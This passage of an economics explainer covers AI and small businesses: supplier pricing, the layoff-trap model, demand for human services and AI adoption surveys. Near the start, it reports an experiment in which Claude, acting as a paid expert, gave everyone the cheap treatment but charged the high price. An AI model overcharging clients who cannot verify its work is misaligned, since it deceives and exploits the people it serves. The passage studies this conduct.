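| AI with data from human markets | −0.3 / 9.3 | 4.8 / 5.3 | 7.6 / 12.3 |

Consumers did worse with AI experts than with human ones in eight of the nine comparisons. With no rules, consumers facing AI experts would have earned more if they had all walked away, which was worth 6.4 points to the group. Most human experts were honest even though cheating would have earned them more, while Claude gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Many consumers seem to have expected this, since with no rules 66% approached a human expert and only 44–50% approached an AI one.

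The liability results are most relevant to professional fees, because the expert has to solve the problem and only the price determines who gains. Competition should have pushed the price down to 5. The AI charged 8 when given only instructions, close to the monopoly price, and 6 when given data from AI markets. The two-point drop moved about six points per group from experts to consumers. So having four competing sellers did not guarantee the low price that the free-entry case predicts.

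Erlei also let human experts choose whether to hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. Some could choose the AI's goal too. With no rules, 58% of consumers went to an expert whose AI aimed to maximise both sides' combined earnings when the goal was visible, up from 20% when it was hidden. The share choosing a purely self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%. A practice might therefore attract clients by credibly disclosing how its software sets fees.

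The experiment does not measure pass-through, since AI did not make either treatment cheaper. The participants were strangers who met once, whereas a bookkeeper wants the client back next year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and its instructions were to maximise earnings. The results show that an expert can profit from AI in a market where clients can't check the work, but not that accountants who use AI will cheat.

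### What an AI supplier can charge

If competition makes practices pass on their savings, it also makes them pass on cost increases. Suppose the only supplier of bookkeeping AI raises every practice's annual bill from $1,800 to $41,800. Under free entry, the fee rises by $400 to $5,718 and the owner still earns $100,000, so the clients pay for the increase. The supplier could keep raising the bill to the $70,000 break-even point, when the fee would be back at $6,000.

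*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a whole economy in which workers build the AI. Firms can use either AI or the workers it can replace, such as data processors and legal clerks. As long as firms use both, the price of AI must equal those workers' wage, or every firm would switch to the cheaper option. Better AI therefore lowers that wage. The firms that use AI are competitive and earn no lasting profit from it, so the workers who build AI gain the most.

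A monopoly supplier in this model produces less AI than competing suppliers would and charges more than the AI costs to make. As a result, replaceable workers' wages fall less, but the economy's total output is lower. When AI has only just become worth using, the monopolist's profit is small and grows roughly with the square of AI's improvement, while the replaceable workers' losses grow in proportion to that improvement. In a simulated example, the profit overtakes those workers' lost wages only when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Suppliers could therefore take a large share later even if their early profits are low.

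Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, look more closely at the firms in the middle. In their model, a single supplier sells to two competing firms, which train its AI further on their own data and sell the result. Their example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, whose legal assistants both use OpenAI's models. Each firm's profit is

(p − u)d − fV − kV²

where p is its price, d is the demand for its product, and u is the supplier's charge each time a customer uses it. V is the amount of training data, f is the supplier's charge per unit of training, and kV² is the cost of preparing the data.

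When computing gets cheaper, the supplier cuts the training charge. The two competing firms then both train on more data, so both products improve and neither gets ahead. Better products attract more use, and the supplier may raise its charge for that use. The supplier and the customers always gain. The firms gain if computing was already cheap, but lose if it was expensive, because they were buying little training and the lower charge saves them little. Stronger competition on quality always reduces the firms' profits, but stronger competition on price can raise them, because the supplier may respond by charging them less.

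Qian and colleagues assume that the firms can't switch to another supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines what being able to switch is worth, using a model in which an AI developer merges with a firm that uses its AI. After the merger, the firm no longer pays a licence fee, so it has more reason to adapt the AI to its work. But it has to stay with that developer even when a newcomer's model would be cheaper to adapt. An accounting group partly owned by an AI company could face the same trade-off if the deal limits which models it can use.

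### Falling AI prices and platform fees

So far, AI prices look more like those of competing suppliers than those of a monopolist. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the average fall since 2023 at 47% a quarter. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of five- to tenfold a year.

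The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter when the level is newly reached and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that suppliers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Open models, which anyone can download and run, also push prices down. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this threatens the leading suppliers less than it appears to, because their own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

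If sorting receipts needs only last year's AI, a supplier can't charge much for it. Preparing complicated tax returns may need the newest model, which would give the supplier more power over the price. Cheaper AI saves the practice little directly in either case. A 13-fold fall in its $1,800 subscription bill would save about $17 per client, and the practice would still spend $10,000 on checking and training. Some of the fall in prices may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors are subsidising users by covering AI companies' losses.

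The suppliers' costs are large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any big listed technology company. Revenue per employee is a poor guide to their profit, because computing is such a large expense. Part of what the practice pays for its subscription goes to the companies that make chips and build data centres.

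In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. He estimated that innovators initially kept around 7%, with competition reducing their profit by about a fifth each year. The practice's AI supplier also gets about two cents per dollar of labour saved, but that is revenue, whereas Nordhaus was estimating profit. His figure is also an average for the whole non-farm business economy, and a company with unusual market power could keep far more.

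Sales platforms show how a supplier can take a large share of what small businesses earn. Etsy, an online marketplace for craft sellers, raised its transaction fee from 5% to 6.5% of each sale in 2022. Apple introduced a reduced rate for small app developers in 2021, but it was still 15% of their sales. In *FTC Sues Amazon for Illegally Maintaining Monopoly Power* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission alleged that many sellers pay Amazon close to half of their revenue, including charges for advertising and delivery, some of which they would otherwise buy elsewhere. These companies can charge so much because they control access to customers. A seller can replace its bookkeeping software without losing buyers, but it may lose them if it leaves Amazon.

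The practice's AI subscriptions cost 0.3% of its revenue. At Etsy's rate, the practice would pay $39,000 a year. An AI company couldn't easily charge that much for software with several close substitutes, but it might be able to if restaurant owners started asking its assistant to find them a bookkeeper.

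## The view that customers' incomes set the limit

On this view, cheaper office work helps a small firm only if its customers, and its customers' customers, have money to spend. The bookkeeping practice's restaurant clients, for example, stay open only while enough people can afford to eat there. Each of the practice's 100 clients brings in $2,800 a year after labour. If 25 of them closed, the practice would lose $70,000 and end up worse off even if it kept its whole $68,200 saving.

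People who hold this view disagree about how AI will affect customers' incomes. Pessimists expect it to eliminate many of the wages that people now spend at small firms. Optimists expect it to make people richer, and think they will then spend more on personal service, which small firms are good at providing.

### The layoff trap

Years before today's AI, writers such as Martin Ford warned that the people who lose their jobs to machines are also the people who buy what the machines make. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) describes investors debating whether consumer demand could collapse in this way. But it isn't obvious why firms would cause such a collapse if they can see it coming.

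Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain it with a model of one industry with N identical firms. Each firm has L jobs. For each job it can pay a worker the wage w or pay c for AI that produces the same output, which saves s = w − c. Some jobs are harder to hand over than others, and k measures how quickly that difficulty grows. A dismissed worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product, while owners spend nothing on it. Each dismissal therefore reduces the industry's sales by

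ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All the firms charge one price, which adjusts until they sell everything they make, so they share the lost sales equally. If a firm automates a fraction α of its jobs and the industry average is ᾱ, its profit is

Π₀ + L(sα − ℓᾱ − ½kα²)

where Π₀ is its profit when nobody automates. The firm's own choice counts fully in the saving but makes up only one part in N of the average. Automating one more job saves it s and costs it just ℓ/N in sales, so it automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. If the owners could decide together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, dismissed workers recover 30% of their pay, and there are very many firms. Each firm then automates twice as much as would be best for the owners as a group. Its best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do,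 which is why foresight doesn't help.

### An example with two firms

Two firms in a town each employ ten workers at $50,000 a year. AI can do any of these jobs for $20,000 a year, and the jobs are easy to hand over (k = 0). The workers spend everything they earn at the two firms. A dismissed worker replaces a fifth of the lost wage with other income, so each dismissal removes $40,000 of spending. Buyers from outside the town spend another $1 million at the firms. Before any dismissals, each firm has $1 million of sales, a wage bill of $500,000 and a profit of $500,000.

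| Annual profit | B keeps its workers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its workers | A $500,000, B $500,000 | A $300,000, B $600,000 |
| A automates | A $600,000, B $300,000 | A $400,000, B $400,000 |

Firm A saves $300,000 by automating. Its former workers spend $400,000 less, half of it at firm A and half at firm B. Firm A is therefore $100,000 better off whatever B does. B has the same incentive, so both automate and each ends up $100,000 worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

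A single owner of both firms would bear the whole $40,000 loss per job and keep the workers. With 100 firms in the industry, each would bear only $400. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst results in industries with many competing firms, a description that fits restaurants and bookkeeping better than search engines. In the model, new entrants worsen the results by dividing the market further. Falling wages reduce the saving from AI, but they end the problem only when workers earn little more than the machines cost.

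The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated job, equal to the part of the lost spending that falls on other firms:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the example, the tax is $20,000 per automated job. Automating a job would then save $30,000 but cost $20,000 in tax and $20,000 in lost sales, so neither firm would do it. A basic income paid to everybody adds the same amount to every profit in the table, and a tax on profits cuts them all by the same percentage, so neither changes which choice is most profitable. Giving workers a share of profits helps somewhat. So does retraining, which raises η, and the tax could pay for it. If dismissed workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

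Governments would have to measure automation at each firm, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records. That might work for a call centre that replaces 500 people. It is harder to see how it would work for a five-person practice where someone left and the others now do the ledgers with a $30 AI subscription. A tax in one country could also push the work abroad.

### Where the lost wages go

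When a firm automates a $50,000 job, $30,000 of the wages becomes profit and $20,000 becomes an AI supplier's revenue. Sales fall only to the extent that these recipients save the money or spend it elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend some of their profit in the industry. To remove the problem, owners would have to spend a share of the saving equal to ℓ/s, which is impossible in the example because that share is 133%. But the model still leaves out any spending from the supplier's $20,000. In a whole economy, engineers and builders would spend part of it, possibly in another town.

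The example also depends on AI being fairly expensive. If AI cost $5,000 a job instead of $20,000, the saving of $45,000 would exceed the lost spending of $40,000, and each firm would earn $550,000 when both automate. The owners would gain, while their former workers would be as badly off as they are when AI costs $20,000. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so this version deserves at least as much attention as the one in which everyone loses.

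When both firms in the example automate, total spending falls from $2 million to $1.2 million. They still make and sell the same amount, so the price falls by 40%. The outside buyers' $1 million now gets them five-sixths of the output instead of half, and the workers' share drops from half to a sixth. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody else's gain, but they count only wages and profits in dollars, which leaves out the outside buyers' large gain. In an extension where AI also raises output, they concede that dollar figures understate what consumers gain. The model is therefore better evidence about firms' revenue than about living standards. Revenue still matters a great deal to a small firm, because a lower price level doesn't reduce its rent or loan repayments until it renegotiates them.

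### Investment and government help

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, asks what it would take for the whole economy to shrink. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, who each want ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

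In his numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. Workers get 60% of income, so on average people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend a basic amount, 38, whatever they earn. Output equals spending, so it is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5%, so on average people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise the basic amount only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

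This leaves out investment. Owners could put their unspent income into new machines and buildings, and central banks could encourage them by cutting interest rates. When Imas adds investment, it has to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a slump. Central banks may be unable to cut rates enough to achieve that, and cheap loans don't help much when firms expect few customers. Imas still thinks an outright contraction is unlikely, because AI would probably spread more gradually than this scenario assumes, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably act first. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a contraction would require wealthy owners to reach a hard limit on what they want and also leave the money uninvested. Patel thought it crazy to suppose that nobody would want to build more data centres in such a world.

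Those data centres could keep national output growing, but they wouldn't necessarily help a café that sells lunch to office workers. The office workers might lose their jobs, and the construction crews might buy their lunch in another city.

Government help may also depend on how suddenly people lose work. Imas told Patel that a rapid increase in unemployment of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency, and that the pandemic had shown how quickly governments can spend in one. He worries more about gradual job losses. American telephone companies took about 20 years to automate their operators' jobs, and many operators moved to worse-paid work. A government might not treat such a slow change as an emergency, even though local businesses had lost some of their trade. Imas's preferred remedy is a public investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's does.

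Unemployment can rise even if most dismissed workers find new jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI costs 70% of a human wage. In the simulation, 94% of dismissed workers find work again at some point, but unemployment still rises by 4.1 percentage points. AI applies for several times as many openings as a person does, so it fills many vacancies that people would otherwise have filled. Even when the simulation bans dismissals, AI reduces human employment by about 5 jobs, compared with 12 when firms can dismiss workers. Estimates of lost spending based only on layoffs therefore leave out the people whom firms never hired.

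### When people get richer

Imas makes the optimistic case in *What will be scarce?*. He starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into the industries that made those things. He expects AI to make other products cheaper too, where buyers don't care who made them. He expects spending to then shift to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the human who provides the service. This includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as crafts.

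The argument relies on income elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when income rises by one percent and prices stay the same. As income rises, a category's share of it grows only if the category's elasticity is above one. Suppose a household earns $60,000, spends $3,000 of it in restaurants and $6,000 on groceries, and then gets a 10% raise. If the elasticity is 1.5 for restaurants and 0.4 for groceries, restaurant spending rises by 15% to $3,450 and grocery spending by 4% to $6,240. The restaurant share of the household's income rises from 5% to 5.2%, and the grocery share falls from 10% to 9.5%.

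One of Imas's reasons for expecting high elasticities in the relational sector is work by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changes in relative prices. But services include banking and software as well as haircuts, so this doesn't show that people were paying for human contact.

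The spending surveys he uses are more relevant. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, so those categories take up a larger share of a rich household's budget. He also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer households spend relatively more on things that take a lot of labour to produce. These comparisons are between different households at one time, and a poor household that became rich might not spend its money the way rich households do now. Hubmer also found that technology has had the opposite effect, reducing the use of labour.

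Imas has tried to measure this preference directly in experiments. People's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. He thinks this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with other people. In a later experiment, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but that of an AI-made one by only 21%. The effect is large, but art is about the most favourable product he could have chosen for finding one. A restaurant owner may not care whether a person or a program sorts her receipts, though she may well want a person she can call when the tax authority writes to her.

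Small firms seem well placed to sell such services. A café owner can remember what her regulars drink, and they can see that she does. Large companies can apparently sell human contact too. Imas opens with Starbucks, a company worth $112 billion, which tried automation and then hired more baristas and brought back handwritten notes on cups. He counts nearly 50 million American jobs in the more relational parts of the economy, many of them in hospitals and public schools. He claims that human work will remain a substantial part of rich economies even if its share of income falls, but that doesn't guarantee the work will be in small businesses.

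### Waiters and player pianos

Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, makes a related argument in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. His examples are jobs that machines could have taken long ago. An inventor built a self-playing piano in 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. The restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets for ordering and paying in 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. At Olive Garden, another chain, customers can pay on a tablet, while a waiter greets them and checks on the meal. The more expensive the restaurant, the less likely it is to use tablets.

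Ozimek says that the country has over 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than ever. Readers of the EIG essay replied that the population has grown about 4.5-fold since 1900 and the number of musicians only about 2.5-fold, so there are little more than half as many per person. One defender answered that richer people have always bought more live music, and that recordings arrived while incomes were rising. He said the same is true of horses, which people also buy more of when they are richer, though there are now far fewer of them. His reply defends the economic argument, but it doesn't show that musicians will keep their work, because a good enough substitute can reduce demand even for something people buy more of as they get richer.

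Ozimek also makes a weaker claim than Imas. He suggests that human contact is a normal good, meaning only that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. Spending on it could therefore grow and still become a smaller part of the economy. But he is more explicit about who needs to have the money. He expects demand for restaurants, trainers and handmade goods to surge after "meaningful redistribution" of income. If pay is still too low, he would have the government top up wages, which could also make it cheaper for a restaurant to keep its waiters. In an interview for Garcia's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), he argued that AI couldn't put huge numbers of office workers out of work without also producing very fast growth, which would give the government the money for such support. He has some practical experience as part-owner of a business with a restaurant, a bar and a bowling alley.

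### Too few rich households

The gains from AI may not be redistributed. One reader objected that Imas assumes they will reach most of the population. If they go to a small group of owners instead, those owners may be too few, and have too little time, to replace everyone else's spending.

Suppose 1,000 households in a town each eat out once a week and spend $60 each time. Restaurants serve them 52,000 dinners a year and take in about $3.1 million. Then 900 households lose their incomes and stop going. Even if the other 100 ate out every night, they would account for only 36,500 dinners a year. If they went twice a week, they would have to spend $300 each time to keep the restaurants' total revenue the same.

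That is possible, and it is the best reply to the objection. Time limits how many dinners rich people can eat, but they can pay more people to cook and serve each one. Expensive restaurants already employ more staff per guest, and a family that can afford it may hire a tutor for one child. Imas accepts that time constraints matter, but he thinks competition for status lets spending rise much further. Even so, 10,400 expensive dinners need about a fifth as many tables as 52,000 ordinary ones. The town might lose most of its restaurants while keeping most of the jobs, and the bookkeeping practice would lose a client with each closure.

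Rich households may also prefer to invest. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it finances data centres. Imas replied that owners will spend more on themselves if the return on investment falls. But Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argued that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most, so in the long run they could own most of the wealth, and they may have little interest in services provided by people.

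Trammell also argues that AI could produce new goods that rich people prefer to human company, an objection that applies even if the gains are widely shared. A Mongolian economist several centuries ago might have predicted that, once horses and yurts became plentiful, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. But people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share. Imas answers that singers are the wrong comparison, because most relational work is more like a doctor's. Even if software does the doctor's paperwork and finds the diagnosis, patients may still pay for a person to explain it. Imas admits that neither of them can settle this with existing data.

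### Evidence that could decide between them

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They acknowledge that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale their model requires. Falling profits alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because ordinary competition can also take away what a firm gained from AI. But under free entry, competition lowers the practice's fee only by its net saving, whereas in the two-firm example the price of one job's output falls by $40,000 and its cost by only $30,000. A price war could make prices fall by more than costs for a while in one trade. The same pattern across many trades, while displaced workers were earning and spending less, would be much harder to explain without something like the layoff trap.

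Imas, who takes the optimistic view, wants surveys that ask people what they would pay for the same service if one task were done by a person or by a machine. Finding that middle-income households would pay more for a human therapist or teacher would support his view more than another result about art. Finding that people would pay more for a human bookkeeper would matter most to professional firms. It would also help to know whether growth in spending on such services comes from many households or a few rich ones.

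Wages in restaurants and care work offer another test. If richer customers are driving job growth, employers have to compete for staff, so jobs and wages should rise together. If office workers are taking these jobs because they have lost better ones, employment could still rise, but wages would fall. Counting new waiters or cafés would therefore not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

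## Which firms use AI, and how much

These arguments concern firms that use AI, and in the autumn of 2026 only a quarter of American firms with employees told the Census Bureau that they did. Other surveys from the same year give figures of nearly 90%, so the estimate depends on who runs the survey and what counts as use.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The best source on the share of American firms that use AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the survey every 12 weeks for a year. The sample covers nonfarm businesses with at least one employee, so it leaves out most small businesses, which have no employees.

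Only about 10% of businesses respond to the survey, though around 117,000 firms still answered the extra questions on AI that the bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Owners who are too busy to fill in a government survey may also be too busy to try new software, in which case the true rate of AI use is lower than the reported one.

The bureau has also changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a restaurant that used a chatbot only to write adverts could truthfully answer no. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), reported use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and then to about 18% under the new question. More than half of the total increase coincided with the change of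 wording.

There was another change in October 2026, when the bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" after an executive order on terminology, and explained that the old name was AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6% of firms using AI in the last survey with the old name and 24.2% in the first with the new one.

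Between December 2025 and May 2026 the rate was 17% to 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. It was 37% among firms with 250 or more staff and under 20% among those with four or fewer. By the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, the overall rate had reached 25.0%. For rates by size, Willison averaged the six surveys up to October 4:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
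|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, AI use barely varies with size. The hypothetical bookkeeping practice, with its staff of five, is in the size group least likely to use AI, slightly behind the smallest firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a review for the Federal Reserve, also found that the smallest firms use AI more than their size would suggest. This may be partly because young firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI.

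A large firm is also more likely to answer yes simply because it has more people. If every worker in the country had a 5% chance of using AI in a way that their firm would report, about 23% of five-person firms would have at least one such worker, and so would nearly every firm of 250. The gap in the table is much smaller than that, so it doesn't show that people in large firms use AI more than people in small ones. This calculation is simplified, because workers in the same firm influence each other and the person filling in the form may not know what everyone is doing.

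Industry matters at least as much as size. In the spring of 2026, the rate of AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. In professional services it was about 33% at the end of 2025. Allen notes that the published data don't break this sector down by trade. If computer firms are raising the average, the rate for small accounting practices could be well below 33%.

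### Why 18% of firms becomes 32%

Responses to the bureau's extra questions, which covered November 2025 to January 2026, show that 18% of firms used AI. The employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers, was 32%.

The two rates differ because most firms are small and most people work for large ones. Allen gives the shares of firms and jobs, to which the table adds the autumn rates of AI use:

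| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting each size group's rate of AI use by its share of firms gives an overall rate of 23%. Weighting by share of jobs gives 34%. Firms with 250 or more staff contribute less than half a percentage point to the 23% and 23 points to the 34%. The jump from 18% to 32% was larger than the one from 23% to 34%, probably because the very largest firms use AI more than others in the top group. In information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% of very large firms use AI.

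The 32% is the share of workers whose firm uses AI. If one marketing team at a company of 10,000 uses a chatbot, all 10,000 employees count toward the 32%.

### What firms use it for

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the bureau's list. They most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%), and least often in production, distribution and buying supplies.

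Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI for some task in 23% of firms, compared with the 18% of firms that used it in a business function. Some workers evidently use AI without their firm having formally adopted it, as a bookkeeper might when asking a free chatbot to soften a reminder about an unpaid invoice. Some firms also use AI in a business function although no worker uses it for a task. Among firms using generative AI, 85% use it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help and 47% for analysing documents. About two-thirds use it for three tasks or fewer.

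Firms that use AI mostly use it to help with existing work. About 66% of users say AI assists with tasks but neither replaces them nor creates new ones. Among firms where AI has replaced tasks, 71% say it replaced only a small number.

Few firms report that AI has cut jobs. In firms' answers, reported by Tabarrok, AI had reduced total employment over the previous six months at 2.0% of firms, increased it at 2.3% and made no difference at the rest, with similar results for small and large firms. These are probably percentages of AI users only, because two years earlier 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of firms used AI. But a firm that doesn't replace someone who leaves may not count this as an effect of AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found in Danish payroll records that employment growth at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff had fallen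 below its earlier rate, through less hiring, not layoffs.

### Broad use and good performance

Firms that use AI more broadly report better commercial performance. Bonney and colleagues find this whether they measure breadth by business functions, workers' tasks or spending on changes such as training and new technology. If broader use causes the better performance, a small firm with one chatbot subscription is missing most of the benefit.

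The correlation doesn't show that using AI makes firms do better, because doing better could also lead firms to use more AI. Suppose the bookkeeping practice wins 20 new clients and can then hire an office manager, who sets up AI for marketing, billing and scheduling. The bureau would record a thriving practice with broad use of AI, even though the clients came first. A capable owner might also be good at both finding clients and choosing software, and a practice in a booming town might do well whatever software it bought. Both measures also come from the same survey, so an optimistic respondent might overstate both the firm's performance and its use of AI.

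*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More productive firms were more likely to use AI, yet nine in ten executives said it had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If they are right, most of the more productive firms that use AI were productive for other reasons.

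Firms that used AI in more functions, or spent more on reorganising around it, were also more likely to report that it had reduced employment. After accounting for these two factors, Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between job cuts and the use of AI in workers' tasks. This fits the earlier bookkeeping example, in which saving a fifth of everybody's time gains the owner nothing until she changes who does what. But a firm that was already planning to shrink might also reorganise and buy AI, so the cause is again uncertain.

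### What small firms pay for

JPMorganChase Institute's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) measures AI use by what owners buy rather than what they say in surveys. The bank's institute tracked payments to more than 500 AI services by 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts from 2019 to 2025. Unlike the Census Bureau, the institute includes owners who work alone.

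| Small firms | Had ever paid for AI by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| All | 17.7% |
| Employer firms | 26.1% |
| Nonemployer firms | 15.3% |
| Information | 39.3% |
| Professional services | 30.3% |
| Education | 29.5% |
| Construction | 8.9% |
| Transport and warehousing | 5.4% |

Money doesn't seem to be the main reason that owners who work alone lag behind. Among employers with revenue of $250,000 or less, 27.6% had paid for AI, compared with 19% of nonemployers with revenue above that. The institute suggests that an owner who does everything herself lacks the time and skills to set up AI. She may also have less use for it. A self-employed plumber, for example, has no staff rota to plan and perhaps few documents to write.

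Newer firms have started paying for AI sooner after opening. Of firms that started in 2025, 6.5% paid for AI in their first month and 10% had within six months, while firms from 2019 took 77 months to reach 10%. Adoption also varies with the owner's age and sex, according to JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* (2026). Millennials' firms have the highest rates, and older owners' firms have been slower to adopt. Among owners from Generation Z, the youngest group, 20% of men's firms and 13.9% of women's had paid for AI.

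Most of these firms spend very little. Median spending fell from about $80 a month in 2022 to nearly $30 by 2025, because cheap chatbot subscriptions brought in new customers. In 2025, 63% of paying firms spent $40 a month or less and 72% paid for only one service. The hypothetical practice spends $150 a month on its five subscriptions, which puts it at the edge of the top 16%.

Spending $30 a month doesn't necessarily mean shallow use, because many of the buyers are one-person firms. The institute's three overall rates imply that about two-thirds of the firms that had ever paid for AI have no employees. For them, $30 a month covers one subscription for the entire workforce, the same amount per person as the practice spends.

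Payment data don't capture the use of free chatbots, AI features inside other software or tools that a firm builds for itself. If the practice's accounting package starts sorting receipts with AI and the price stays the same, the bank sees no change in its payments. An owner who pays for ChatGPT with a personal card would presumably be missing too. But "ever paid" also counts firms that have since stopped. One month's subscription in 2023 makes a firm an adopter permanently, so the 17.7% can fall only if adopters close or new firms lower the share. In 2025 alone, 12% of firms paid for generative AI.

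### Why other surveys report more

Business groups and software companies publish much higher figures. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported in 2025 that 58% of small businesses used generative AI. Intuit, which sells the bookkeeping software QuickBooks, found that 88% of the British small businesses it surveyed used AI regularly, up from 68% in October 2025, according to Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026). The British government's survey found that 32% of businesses used AI.

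These organisations may reach owners who are more comfortable with technology than most, and they tend to ask a looser question. An owner who sometimes has a chatbot tidy up an email can truthfully tell them that she uses generative AI and tell the Census Bureau that her business didn't use it in the past two weeks.

Other sources mainly cover large or unusual firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey figure of nearly nine in ten for AI adoption, but 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. It also cites a figure of 55.9% for September 2026 from Ramp, a corporate card company that measures the share of its customers that paid for AI that month. Firms that manage their expenses through Ramp are probably not typical. Even among Ramp's customers, small firms use AI less, and AI is spreading fastest among medium-sized and large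 firms, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

Allen compares the Census Bureau's 18% estimate of AI use with the 78% in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks executives and weights their answers by employment. He thinks the most important difference is which firms each survey counts. But the Census Bureau's own employment-weighted figure is 32%, so weighting explains only 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the rest must come from the question or from the people answering it. Allen mentions that respondents may have become used to reading the Census Bureau's question as being about substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

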